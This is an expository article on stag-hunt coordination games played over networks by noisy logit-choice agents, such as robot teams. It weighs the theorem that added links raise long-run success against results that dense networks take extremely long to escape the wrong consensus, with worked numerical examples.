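# Does Adding Network Links Make a Group of Noisy Decision-Makers More Accurate?

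## The question, the game and the rule of noisy choice

A network coordination game is a mathematical model of a group whose members each choose between two actions and do better when they match the members linked to them. Researchers use such games to study how people adopt a new technology, how revolutions start and how machines divide work. A simple example is a team of robots facing a job too heavy for any one of them. A robot that starts while its partners hold back wastes its effort. If every robot holds back, they lose nothing, but the job stays undone. Each robot watches a few of the others and decides for itself whether to work, with no central controller. Sometimes it decides badly, because it miscalculates or fails to carry out the action it calculated.

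An engineer who can add communication links to such a team would want to know whether they make it more likely that all the robots choose correctly. Links could help, because a single partner's error matters less to a robot that watches many others, but a robot surrounded by others who hold back also has more reason to hold back. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate*, proved for one model that every added link raises the long-run chance that all agents choose correctly. They compared the result to the wisdom of crowds, the finding that a pooled judgment is often more accurate than most of the individual judgments in it. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, gave the fullest version of the model, which consists of a game, a rule for choosing and a standard of success.

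### Links and payoffs

The model has N agents. A link joins two agents who affect each other's payoffs, and an agent's degree is its number of links. Links work in both directions, and the network is connected, which means that a chain of links leads from any agent to any other. For example, four robots in a circle, each linked to the robot on either side, form a ring in which every robot has degree 2. Adding links between the robots that face each other across the circle makes the network complete, so every robot is linked to all the others and has degree 3. Both networks are regular, which means that all agents in the network have the same degree. A star, in which one robot is linked to the other three and those three are not linked to each other, is not regular because the central robot has degree 3 and the others have degree 1.

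Every agent plays either 1, the joint task, or 0, the safe option, and plays the same action towards all its neighbours. The task difficulty θ, a number from 0 to 1, is the cost per link of playing 1. A single link gives an agent these payoffs:

| | Neighbour plays 1 | Neighbour plays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 1 − θ | −θ |
| Agent plays 0 | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

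Two linked agents have two stable outcomes. If both play 1, switching lowers an agent's payoff from 1 − θ to 0. If both play 0, switching lowers it from 0 to −θ. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by switching alone. This depends on θ being between 0 and 1. If θ were above 1, an agent would play 0 even if its partner played 1, and if θ were below 0, it would play 1 even if its partner played 0.

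Game theory has two ways of ranking such outcomes. The payoff-dominant action is the one that pays everyone most if all play it. In this game that is action 1 for every θ below 1, because 1 − θ is then positive. The risk-dominant action is the one that pays more against a neighbour who is equally likely to play either. Playing 1 against such a neighbour has an expected payoff of ½(1 − θ) − ½θ, or ½ − θ, so action 1 is risk-dominant when θ is below 1/2 and action 0 when θ is above it. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, states the same condition as a cut-off, which is how probable it must be that the neighbour plays an action before matching it is worthwhile. The risk-dominant action has a cut-off below one half, and here the cut-off for action 1 is θ. The two rankings can disagree. At θ = 0.7, everyone earns most if all play 1, but playing 1 is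 worthwhile for an agent only if it is more than 70% sure that its neighbour will too.

On a network, payoffs add up over links. An agent with d neighbours, n of whom play 1, gets

payoff from playing 1 = n − θd

and 0 from playing 0. It therefore does better by working whenever the share of its neighbours who work is larger than θ. All 1 and all 0 are stable on every network.

They need not be the only stable outcomes, although Zhang and Vasconcelos write that they are. Suppose six robots form two triangles joined by a single link, with θ = 0.4, and one triangle works while the other stays idle. The idle robot on the connecting link has one working neighbour in three, which is too few for it to start working. The working robot at the other end has two in three, which is enough for it to continue, so no robot changes its choice. The error does not affect their theorem, because the proof does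 not depend on how many stable outcomes there are.

Adding up payoffs was a modelling decision, and earlier versions of the model differ on it. *Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games* (Zhang and Vasconcelos, 2023) divided the benefit from each working neighbour by the agent's degree, so benefits were averaged while costs still grew with every link. Zhang and Vasconcelos's 2024 version also adds up benefits, but it sets the cost per link at θ/N, so the risk-dominant action changes at θ = N/2 instead of θ = 1/2. The 2024 game is otherwise the same as the 2026 one.

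### Choosing with mistakes

Agents revise their actions one at a time. At each step chance picks one agent, who sees what its neighbours are currently doing and chooses again. An agent that never erred would take whichever action pays more. Under logit choice, which this literature also calls log-linear learning, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff). Playing 0 always pays 0, and exp(0) is 1, so the rule comes down to

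probability of playing 1 = exp(β(n − θd)) / [1 + exp(β(n − θd))]

In the ring of four, with θ = 0.3 and β = 2, a robot with one of its two neighbours working gets a payoff of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 from playing 1. Since exp(0.8) is about 2.23, the robot works with probability 2.23/3.23, or 69%. If both neighbours are working, the payoff from playing 1 is 1.4 and the probability rises to 94%. If neither is working, the payoff is −0.6, but the robot still works 23% of the time. The robot makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. It errs 31% of the time when 0.4 is at stake, 23% when 0.6 is, and 6% when 1.4 is.

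The rationality parameter β sets how reliably agents pick the action with the higher payoff. At β = 0 they choose each action with equal probability. At β = 5 the robot with one working neighbour works 88% of the time, up from 69% at β = 2, and as β goes to infinity its error rate falls to zero. Wang and colleagues keep β finite and give every agent the same value. Only the product of β and payoff enters the rule, so β has meaning only relative to the unit of payoff, and doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling β. Links can therefore affect reliability too. A robot with two of its four neighbours working sees the same proportion as a robot with one of two, but the payoff difference between its actions is twice as large, so at β = 2 it makes the better choice 83% of the time.

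The formula is much older than its use in games. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces this kind of random choice back to Thurstone's work in psychology in 1927. Economists know the formula best from Daniel McFadden, who used it to analyse choices between separate options, such as ways of travelling to work. In McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, the two-option version has the same form as the robots' rule. The chance of picking an option depends on how much more it is worth than the other. McFadden recalls there that this approach grew out of the choice theories of Luce and Marschak, and that it began with a problem about how planners select highway routes. He received half of the 2000 economics prize for this work, according to the Nobel Prize's page *Daniel L. McFadden*.

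Lawrence Blume brought the rule into games between neighbours with *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993). He lets choice be random because agents experiment, their preferences vary and, most important, their reasoning has limits that the model leaves out. For engineered agents, Wang and colleagues mention limits on computing and, with AI agents in mind, hallucinations. These reasons would equally justify a rule under which agents err at a fixed rate however much payoff they lose, and Blume treats such a rule alongside the logit one. The exponential form is attractive mathematically because, in certain games, it yields an exact formula for what the whole group does.

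### The potential function

The right kind of game is one with a potential function. This function, Φ, assigns one number to each joint choice, that is, to each complete list of who plays what, and the number changes exactly as an agent's own payoff changes when that agent switches. Many games have no such function. The stag hunt on a network always has one, whatever the network, and it is a plain sum over links:

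- a link contributes 1 − θ if both its ends play 1;
- it contributes θ if both play 0;
- it contributes 0 if they differ.

To check this, suppose an agent with n working neighbours out of d switches from 0 to 1. Its n links to working neighbours each go from 0 to 1 − θ, and its other d − n links each go from θ to 0. The total change is n(1 − θ) − (d − n)θ = n − θd, which is the agent's gain in payoff.

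The potential Φ reflects what agents would lose by changing their action, not the sum of their payoffs. An agent who stops working while its partner works forgoes 1 − θ, and one who starts working while its partner is idle loses θ. Two idle agents therefore add θ to Φ even though they earn nothing, and when the task is hard they have a strong incentive to stay idle.

The potential Φ is highest at all 1 if θ is below 1/2 and at all 0 if θ is above 1/2, and the two tie at exactly 1/2. No link can contribute more than the larger of θ and 1 − θ, and a link contributes that much only if both its ends play the same action. On a connected network, every link can do this only if everybody plays the same action. The maximum of Φ is therefore the number of links times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. Wang and colleagues prove the same result with matrix algebra.

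The model defines the correct action as the one that maximises the potential function when everyone plays it. This is 1 for tasks with θ below 1/2 and 0 for tasks with θ above 1/2, so the correct action is always risk-dominant. It is not always payoff-dominant, because when θ is between 1/2 and 1 the model counts holding back as correct even though every agent would earn more if all worked. Whether "correct" is the right word in that range is open to dispute.

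### The long run and the success probability

Agents who keep revising by the logit rule carry the group from one joint choice to another without end. Over a very long time, the share of time that the group spends in each joint choice approaches a fixed value. These shares make up the stationary distribution, which has the form

share of time in joint choice a = exp(βΦ(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(βΦ) over all 2^N joint choices and merely makes the shares add up to 1.

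The reason is that moves between neighbouring states balance. Suppose two joint choices, A and B, differ only in what one agent plays. Under the logit rule, a move from A to B is exp(β × gain) times as likely as a move from B to A, where the gain is the change in that agent's payoff from A to B. This gain equals Φ(B) − Φ(A). So if the group's time in each state is proportional to exp(βΦ), it moves from A to B as often as from B to A, and the share of time spent in each state stays the same. Blume showed that under the logit rule this pairwise balance holds if the game has a potential function and fails if it has none.

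Physicists studied this formula earlier and call it the Gibbs distribution. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) identifies the revision process with Glauber dynamics, a standard model of how the atoms in a magnet flip, with 1/β as the temperature. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026) describes the distribution as the most random one compatible with a given tendency towards high potential, and β sets the strength of that tendency.

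The success probability is the stationary probability that all agents play the correct action at once. The ring of four robots with θ = 0.3 has only 16 joint choices, so this probability is easy to compute by hand. The potential is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 when all four robots work (play 1) and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 when all four play 0. It is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for each of the four joint choices in which exactly three robots work, because two links join working pairs and the other two join robots that differ, which adds nothing.

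| β | All four work (success) | Exactly three work | None works | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 25% | 6% | 63% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 6% | 36% |
| 2 | 69% | 17% | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

This standard is severe, because three robots working out of four counts as a failure. At β = 1 the average robot is working 66% of the time, but all four work together only 29% of the time. The gap widens as the group grows. If a hundred agents were each right 99% of the time, independently of one another, they would all be right at once only 37% of the time. A group can therefore have a low success probability even when its agents are nearly always right.

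The stationary distribution gives the long-run probability of each state, meaning the chance of finding the group in that state at a moment very far from the start. The process approaches this distribution from every initial joint choice, but the group keeps moving between states. Even with very little noise, as Blume remarks, the population's behaviour "never really settles down". A team with a success probability of 69% keeps leaving the correct joint choice and returning to it, and spends 31% of its time elsewhere.

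The stationary distribution also doesn't show how long the group takes to approach it, and Blume warns that "for economic analysis the long run may be too long." If the four robots have β = 20, they almost never err, and the stationary probability that all four work is practically 1. But if all four start out idle, the first robot to revise has two idle neighbours and starts work with a probability of only about six in a million. On average, about 163,000 revisions pass before any robot starts work.

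As β goes to infinity, all the stationary probability concentrates on the joint choice with the highest potential, whatever the network. Links then affect only how quickly the group reaches that choice, as Wang and colleagues point out. With finite β, links affect both the speed and the probability of success, and researchers' disagreement about links concerns this case.

Wang, Vasconcelos and their co-authors hold that more links make noisy agents more accurate, because every added link in their model raises the success probability. Researchers who study how soon a group reaches the correct action find that a dense network can keep the group on the wrong action for a very long time. In classical research on the wisdom of crowds, people estimate a quantity, and the group is accurate because their errors cancel out. Links can reduce this accuracy by leading people to copy one another's errors.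 Researchers who study groups searching for good solutions to a hard problem find that sparse networks can do better, because their members do not all settle on the same early answer.

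## The case that every added link helps

In 2023, Zhang and Vasconcelos studied regular networks with averaged benefits. Their proof that success rises with degree applied only above a certain degree. In 2024, they switched to summed benefits and proved that adding a single link to any connected network raises success. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos restated this theorem in 2026 for the game described above and worked out how far links can make up for unreliable agents. The theorem has a short proof and holds for any number of agents, any connected network and any finite β above zero.

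### Why a new link favours the correct action

Take two agents, i and j, who have no link between them, and give them one. Suppose that θ is below 1/2, so the correct action is 1. In the stationary distribution, the share of each joint choice is proportional to its weight, exp(βΦ). The new link adds one term to Φ, and the size of that term depends only on what i and j play. The link therefore multiplies the weight of each joint choice by

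- exp(β(1 − θ)) if i and j both play 1;
- exp(βθ) if both play 0;
- 1 if they differ.

When θ is below 1/2, exp(β(1 − θ)) is the largest of these multipliers. It applies to the correct joint choice, all 1, because i and j both play 1 there. The sum of all weights grows by a smaller factor, because it includes joint choices with smaller multipliers, so the share of all 1 rises. When θ is above 1/2, exp(βθ) is the largest multiplier, and the share of all 0 rises by the same argument. When θ is exactly 1/2, the two multipliers are equal, and a new link makes both all 1 and all 0 more likely.

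The same reasoning gives the size of the gain:

new success probability = old success probability × (largest multiplier / average multiplier)

The average here weights each joint choice by its old share. A link adds a lot if its two agents often disagree or are often wrong together. It adds almost nothing if both are nearly always right already, and nothing at β = 0, where all the multipliers equal 1.

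Adding links one after another leads to the complete network, which therefore has the highest success probability of any network with the same agents. The theorem compares a network with the same network plus a link. When neither of two networks contains the other, the arrangement of the links matters as well as their number, so a network with 20 links is not necessarily more accurate than one with 15.

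Both published proofs miscalculate how a new link changes the potential. They omit a constant from the potential, which in effect subtracts θ from every link's contribution but doesn't change any joint choice's share. On this scale, a new link adds 1 − 2θ if both agents it connects play 1, −θ if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Zhang and Vasconcelos give the change as 0 whenever at least one of the two agents plays 0, and the 2026 paper repeats this error. It gives too much weight to joint choices in which the two agents differ, none of which is the correct joint choice. The conclusion still holds, because the correct value widens the margin in the inequality.

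### Three robots and a third link

Suppose robot A is linked to B and B is linked to C, with θ = 0.3 and β = 2. Adding a link from A to C turns this path into a triangle. The new link multiplies the weight of a joint choice by exp(1.4), or about 4.06, if A and C both work, by exp(0.6), or about 1.82, if both are idle, and by 1 if they differ.

| Who works | Weight on the path | Multiplier | Weight on the triangle | Share on the path | Share on the triangle |
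|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 16.44 | 4.06 | 66.69 | 49.1% | 73.8% |
| B and one of the others | 8.11 | 1 | 8.11 | 24.2% | 9.0% |
| A and C | 1.00 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Only A or only C | 3.64 | 1 | 3.64 | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| Only B | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Nobody | 3.32 | 1.82 | 6.05 | 9.9% | 6.7% |

The average multiplier on the path is 2.70, so the success probability grows by a factor of 4.06/2.70, or about 1.5. Added links also help larger groups. The ring of four robots succeeds 69% of the time at these values. Adding a link across the ring raises this to 82%, and adding a second, which completes the network, raises it to 92%.

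One wrong joint choice, in which A and C work while B is idle, rises from 3.0% to 4.5% because it too gets the largest multiplier. The wrong consensus, in which nobody works, falls from 9.9% to 6.7%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that either. With θ = 0.45 and the same β, the third link raises success from 32% to 46% and also raises the wrong consensus from 22% to 25%. A link favors both kinds of agreement, almost equally when θ is close to 1/2. The ratio of success to wrong consensus always improves, because all 1 is exp(βL(1 − 2θ)) times as likely as all 0 on any network with L links, however the links are arranged. From the path to the triangle, this ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.8 at θ = 0.45 and from 5 to 11 at θ = 0.3.

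The theorem counts a group as successful only if every agent is right at once, but a similar result holds for individual agents and smaller groups. Adding a link never lowers any agent's chance of playing the correct action, or the chance that every agent in a chosen subset plays it. This follows from an inequality that physicists proved in the 1960s about magnets in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up with each other and with an outside field. Strengthening any of these tendencies never makes any atom less aligned with the field on average. A link in the stag hunt has the same two effects, because it draws two agents towards matching each other and tilts both towards the correct action. On the path, A and C each work 70% of the time and B works 76% of the time. On the triangle, all three work 85% of the time, so B gains even though it has no new link.

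### Trading links for reliability

A designer who can't make the agents more reliable may be able to link them instead. For regular networks the exchange has a simple formula. Suppose that m agents play 1 on a network of degree K. With the constant left out, the potential is the number of links between working agents minus θKm. Each working agent has at most K working neighbours, and every link has two ends, so at most mK/2 links can join working pairs. The potential is therefore at most mK(1/2 − θ), and it reaches this ceiling when everybody works. Putting the ceiling in place of the true potential for every joint choice can only make the sum of the weights larger, and it turns that sum into a binomial expansion. For either correct action the result is

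success probability ≥ [1 + exp(−βK|1/2 − θ|)]^(−N)

If half of an agent's K neighbours play 1 and half play 0, its two actions differ in payoff by K|1/2 − θ|, and under logit choice it picks the correct one with probability 1/[1 + exp(−βK|1/2 − θ|)]. The right-hand side of the bound is the probability that N such agents, choosing independently, would all be right, and a regular network does at least as well.

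Setting the bound equal to a target success probability s and solving for β gives a level of reliability that is certain to be enough:

β = ln[s^(1/N) / (1 − s^(1/N))] / (K|1/2 − θ|)

For 14 agents with θ = 0.3 and a target of 90%, this comes to 24.4/K. A ring needs a β of at most 12.2, and a complete network, where K is 13, needs at most 1.9. Group size matters much less than the number of links per agent. Ten times as many agents with the same number of links each would need a β only 47% higher. Task difficulty matters a great deal when θ is near 0.5. The formula gives a β four times as high at θ = 0.45 as at θ = 0.3.

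Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos conclude that the minimum β is proportional to 1/K. They prove this only for the upper bound, and the exact minimum does not follow the rule exactly. Four agents with θ = 0.3 need a β of 2.88 on a ring to succeed 90% of the time. Proportionality would predict 1.92 on the complete network, where the true figure is 1.88. The upper bound overstates both requirements about threefold, giving 9.1 for the ring and 6.0 for the complete network. It is so high because it assumes evenly split neighbours. In a group that is mostly right, an agent on the ring usually has two working neighbours, and then 1.4 is at stake in its choice instead of 0.4.

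The 2026 paper illustrates the theorems with 14 agents and θ = 0.3. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos calculated the success probability on regular networks of different degrees, and at every finite β a higher degree gave a higher probability. In another calculation they placed new links at random between unlinked agents, and success rose as the links accumulated. They also plotted the exact minimum β against the bound, and both fall as the degree grows. These calculations show the size of an effect that the theorem already guarantees, so they are not independent evidence for it. The size is considerable, as the success probabilities for the sparsest and the densest regular networks show:

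| β | Ring of 14 (14 links) | Complete network of 14 (91 links) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 28% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.5, the agents on the ring almost never all work at once, while equally unreliable agents on the complete network do so most of the time. By β = 5, the agents on the ring all work at once almost as often as those on the complete network, and the difference vanishes as β goes to infinity.

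The claim that success always rises with the degree of a regular network rests on a lemma with gaps. According to the lemma, if the number of agents is even and the network is not yet complete, one can always raise every agent's degree by one by pairing off unlinked agents and linking each pair. A counterexample is a network of six agents in two teams of three, where each agent is linked to all three members of the other team and to nobody in its own (known as K3,3). Every new link would have to join two members of the same team, and three agents can't pair off. For an odd number of agents, the lemma relies on pairing off the whole group twice, which is impossible. That case is easy to repair, because a classical theorem of graph theory guarantees that one can add closed loops that together pass through every agent once.

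K3,3 needs a separate argument because no network of degree 4 contains it. Direct calculation shows that the higher degree still does better. With θ = 0.3 and β = 1, K3,3 succeeds 37% of the time, while the only regular network of degree 4 on six agents succeeds 62% of the time. This exception doesn't affect the link-addition theorem or the lower bound on success, since neither depends on the lemma.

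Links usually use resources, which a designer has to weigh against the gain. In *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization*, Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos (2025) gave each link a strength between 0 and 1 that scales the payoffs on it. Their designer minimises the inverse of the success probability plus a penalty on the total strength of all links. They proved that if any two agents may be linked, linking every pair with equal strength is an optimal design. They also proved that once agents are reliable enough, the optimal strength falls as β rises.

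The reason is that doubling the strength of every link doubles all payoffs, which has the same effect as doubling β. The designer of a more reliable team can therefore use less linking and still get a higher success probability. Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos found this pattern in a numerical example with 20 agents.

The charge can also outweigh most of the gain. One of the paper's examples has five agents in a line, with β = 1, a charge of 5 per unit of strength and a task equivalent to θ = 0.6, so that holding back is correct. With the optimal link strengths, which are between 0.51 and 0.54, the agents succeed only about 6% of the time, compared with 3% if they flipped coins and 11% with all links at full strength. Stronger links would help these agents, but the added charge would exceed the benefit to the designer.

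### Why the authors speak of a wisdom of crowds

All three papers on link addition use "the wisdom of crowds" to mean that a well-connected group can be reliable even though its members are not. The robots' choice rule shows how this happens. Let θ = 0.3 and β = 2, and suppose that one of a robot's neighbours is idle by mistake while the rest are working. The robot wrongly stays idle 65% of the time if that is its only neighbour, 31% if it has two neighbours, 10% if it has three and 3% if it has four. A robot with more neighbours is less likely to pass the mistake on, because one neighbour is a smaller part of what it sees and because it has more at stake.

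Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos describe the process as aggregating information from neighbours. But all agents in the model face the same known θ, and none has private evidence about which action is correct, so an agent learns from a neighbour's action only which action it would currently benefit from matching. The comparison with the wisdom of crowds therefore fits the outcome better than the cause. Agents correct one another by responding to what the others do, which they could not do without links, and their errors do not cancel out.

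The theorem does not give the average time until all agents first play the correct action. Zhang and Vasconcelos left this quantity, called the expected hitting time, to future work in their 2023 paper.

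## The case that dense networks get stuck on the wrong action

If the hitting time is very long, a group that starts on the wrong action may keep choosing it for longer than any real team exists, in which case its long-run accuracy has no practical use.

Economists raised this concern decades before the link-addition theorem. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) studied how who meets whom affects large populations that learn to coordinate while making occasional mistakes. He concluded that history largely determines what people do if everybody interacts with everybody, but that the risk-dominant action can plausibly take over within a reasonable time if people interact only with a few neighbours.

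Ellison's agents err at a fixed rate, however much is at stake, so how long a network stays stuck on the wrong action depends on how many mistakes it takes to escape. On a complete network, an idle agent wants to work only if more than a share θ of the others are working. With θ = 0.3, six of 20 agents, or 300 of 1,000, must start working by mistake before anyone wants to join them. On a ring, one or two neighbouring mistakes are enough, however many agents there are.

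### Twenty robots that all start idle

The same contrast appears under logit choice. Take 20 robots with θ = 0.3 and β = 5, all idle at the start. On a ring, a robot with two idle neighbours loses 0.6 by working, so it starts in only 4.7% of its revisions, and the first robot starts after about 21 revisions on average. Each of its neighbours now gains 0.4 by joining and does so in 88% of its revisions. The lone worker would still do better to stop, but 65% of the time a neighbour joins before it does. Once two adjacent robots are working, each stops in only 12% of its revisions, so the ends of the cluster advance about seven times as often as they retreat. On average, all 20 robots first work together after fewer than 300 revisions, or 15 per robot.

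On the complete network, the first robot to start working has 19 idle neighbours and loses 5.7 by starting. The second loses 4.7, because one of its neighbours is already working, and the next four lose 3.7, 2.7, 1.7 and 0.7. The seventh is the first to gain. A small group of workers has no boundary from which it can spread, because every worker is linked to every idle robot and would do better to stop. The group nearly always dissolves before it reaches seven.

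When a robot gives up payoff, the potential function Φ falls by the same amount. Φ therefore has to fall by 0.6 on the ring before the group can move towards full work, and by 5.7 + 4.7 + 3.7 + 2.7 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 19.2 on the complete network. In the complete network's stationary distribution, any particular joint choice with six workers is exp(5 × 19.2), or about 5 × 10⁴¹, times rarer than all robots being idle. There are 38,760 ways to choose the six, which shortens the wait to the order of 10³⁷ revisions. An exact calculation gives an average of about 7 × 10³⁷ revisions, or about 2 × 10²¹ years at a billion revisions a second.

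The waiting buys very little accuracy, because the ring's long-run success probability is already 97.9%. Two networks between these extremes, in which each robot on the circle also has links to its second-nearest or third-nearest neighbours, show where the gains end and the delays begin:

| Network of 20 robots | Links per robot | Potential lost on the way | exp(5 × loss) | Long-run success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
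| Ring | 2 | 0.6 | 20 | 97.9% |
| Ring with second neighbours | 4 | 1.4 | 1,100 | over 99.99% |
| Ring with third neighbours | 6 | 2.6 | 440,000 | over 99.99% |
| Complete | 19 | 19.2 | 5 × 10⁴¹ | over 99.99% |

The fourth column gives only the rough scale of the wait because it ignores how many places a cluster can start in. Even so, going from two links to four removes nearly all the remaining error and moderately lengthens the wait, while further links add delay with almost no gain in accuracy.

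### Where the links lead

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, worked out the hitting time for any network of reliable agents. Suppose that the agents in a set S are working and everyone else is idle. In the units used for the robots, the potential is then lower than when all are idle by

loss(S) = ½ [cut(S) − (1 − 2θ) × vol(S)]

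where cut(S) is the number of links between a worker and an idle agent, and vol(S) is the sum of the workers' degrees. One robot on the ring has a cut of 2 and a volume of 2, which gives 0.6. Six robots on the complete network of 20 have a cut of 84 and a volume of 114, which gives 19.2.

Now let the agents start work one at a time, in some order. The loss rises and falls along the way, and each order has a peak. The barrier, B, is the lowest peak that any order can achieve. Montanari and Saberi proved that when β is large,

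hitting time ≈ exp(βB)

up to factors that matter less and less, relative to this exponential, as β grows. The formula uses the worst starting point, which need not be the one in which everyone is idle. If some agents are already working, B is the barrier for those who remain, who get some help from their working neighbours. The hardest step in the proof shows that the easiest route never requires a worker to go back to being idle.

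For the complete network, B is about θ²N²/2, so it grows with the square of the number of agents. For a ring in which each agent has links to its k nearest neighbours on either side, B is at most 2k², whatever the number of agents. Montanari and Saberi also obtained results for three broader families of networks, all for θ below 1/2:

- In networks laid out in space, such as grids, where links reach only a limited distance, B stays below a fixed ceiling as the network grows.
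- In random regular networks, where every agent has k links to partners picked at random, B grows at least in proportion to N if θ is above 1/k.
- In small-world networks, which are grids with some extra long-range links, the outcome depends on how quickly such links become rarer with distance. If they are common enough at long range and the advantage of the correct action is small enough, B again grows at least in proportion to N. If most of them are short, the proven minimum grows only slightly faster than a constant, as log N / log log N.

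A square grid, wrapped round at its edges so that every robot has four links, shows how spatial structure helps work spread. With θ = 0.3, working is a robot's better choice only if at least two of its neighbours work. The first three workers lower the potential by 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, a total of 1.6. The fourth can complete a two-by-two square, which gives it two working neighbours and raises the potential by 0.8. The first robot to join along a flat side of the square has only one working neighbour and lowers the potential by 0.2, but the robot next to it then has two and raises it by 0.8. The block grows row by row, and the potential never falls more than 1.6 below its starting value, however large the grid is. Physicists call this process nucleation, and it also makes a droplet grow once it passes a critical size.

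A random regular network can have the same number of robots and four links per robot, yet its barrier rises with every robot added. Its links lead to random places, so most neighbours of a group of workers have no other working neighbours, and the group has no compact edge from which to spread. Montanari and Saberi's main point, based on this comparison, is that speed depends on whether the links are local enough for a small group of workers to have most of its links inside the group, not on the number of links per agent or in total. This corrects a natural reading of Ellison.

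The condition that θ be above 1/k excludes cases where one working neighbour out of k is enough to make working worthwhile. In those cases, a single mistake can spread through any connected network of degree k without further losses. At θ = 0.3, this applies to every connected network in which no agent has more than three links, including random ones.

A mostly sparse network can be slow because of one dense part. Montanari and Saberi showed that tightly connected groups with few links to the outside dominate the hitting time, since such a group can stay idle long after everyone around it has started work. They also showed that the contrast between grids and well-connected random networks holds for a wide class of rules under which agents sometimes err, including Ellison's, and not just for the logit rule.

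### How long the starting point matters

A related measure is the mixing time, the time the process takes to come close to its stationary distribution from every possible starting state. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) proves bounds on it for finite β as well as in the limit.

Their bound for an arbitrary network uses its cutwidth. Put the agents in a line, count the links that pass over each gap between neighbours in the line, and take the largest count. The cutwidth, χ, is the smallest value that any ordering of the agents can give. It is 2 for a ring and 100 for a complete network of 20. For the robots' game with θ below 1/2, the bound is

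mixing time ≤ 2N³ × exp(χβ) × [Nβ(1 − θ) + 1]

For the ring of 20 with θ = 0.3 and β = 5, this bound guarantees mixing within about 25 billion revisions. That estimate is very conservative, but for the complete network the exponential factor alone is exp(500).

Auletta and colleagues then treated the two extremes separately. On the complete network, they bounded the mixing time from above and below by exponentials in β times the barrier between the less favoured consensus and the other one. The lower bound shows that the delay is real and not just a weakness of the general bound. The barrier is highest when neither action is risk-dominant, at θ = 1/2. For 20 robots, it is 50 at that value and 19.2 at θ = 0.3. On the ring, their sharper result covers only θ = 1/2, where the mixing time is at least of the order of exp(β) and at most of the order of exp(β) × N log N, so the exponent does not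 grow with the number of agents.

If a group will not reach its stationary distribution in any relevant time, its starting point predicts its behavior better than that distribution does, which fits Ellison's remark about history. For the 20 robots on the complete network with β = 5, a difference of two robots at the start can reverse the likely outcome. If seven are working at the start, there is a 97% chance that the group reaches full work before it becomes entirely idle. If five are working, there is a 95% chance that it becomes entirely idle first, and it then stays close to that state for the 10³⁷ revisions calculated above.

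Computer scientists describe such long-lived behaviour with metastable distributions, patterns of play that last a very long time but not forever. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* proves that, on a complete network with θ = 1/2, a group that starts in full agreement stays close to it for longer than any power of N, provided β is large enough relative to (log N)/N. On a ring, the group soon approaches a mixture of all 1 and all 0. If one action is preferred, a fixed number of agents playing it at the start is enough to make consensus on it nearly certain, however large the ring is. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2012) extends this description to a class of potential games whose potential keeps roughly the same shape as the number of players grows. Groups in these games reach a metastable pattern quickly if β is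 not too large.

More recent work gives guarantees for finite times, but none shows that the dense network at β = 5 would escape the wrong action in a reasonable time. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved the first such bound for log-linear learning in general potential games. The bound grows as exp(4β) when the potential is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the β it requires makes it exponential in the number of players. They argue that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding the highest potential is computationally hard. Their theorem also assumes at least four actions per player, so it does not directly cover the robots. *Airdrop Games* (2025) has tight bounds on mixing and hitting times for a game in which a project succeeds once enough agents contribute. Higher costs of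 contributing lengthen the wait in that game, but it has no network links to vary.

### Matching the noise to the links

The complete network's barrier delays the group in proportion to exp(βB), so less reliable agents, which have a lower β, escape the wrong action sooner. The bound from Wang and colleagues also shows that agents with more links don't need to be as reliable, which suggests that comparing networks at equal β is unfair to dense ones.

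Lowering β from 5 to 0.52 removes the deep trap for the 20 robots on the complete network, which still succeeds 98% of the time in the long run, about the same as the ring at β = 5. A robot whose neighbours are all idle now starts work 4.9% of the time, and as more robots start, the many possible combinations of workers make up for almost all of the lost potential. From an idle start, the group first reaches full work after about 230 revisions on average. At the same β, the robots on a ring would all be working at once less than 0.01% of the time. A designer who can choose both the noise and the links can therefore make a dense network fast and accurate even with very unreliable agents.

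Permanently lowering β no longer solves the problem in larger groups, because success in the model means that every agent is right at the same moment. With 1,000 agents on a complete network and θ = 0.3, a 98% probability of success requires a β of about 0.0155. At that level an idle group is trapped again, for more than 10⁵⁰ revisions. At β = 0.01 an idle group does not get trapped, and in the long run about 99.9% of the agents are working at any time, but all 1,000 work at once only about 40% of the time.

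The designer can avoid this by changing β over time. If the agents start idle at β = 0.01, nearly all of them are working after fewer than 15 revisions each. Raising β then removes the last errors, because the group is already past the point where it might fall back into idleness. Wang and colleagues mention a general version of this method, in which agents gradually become more rational, and compare it to annealing, the slow cooling of a material. The method requires control over the agents' noise, which an engineer may have but nobody has over a population of people.

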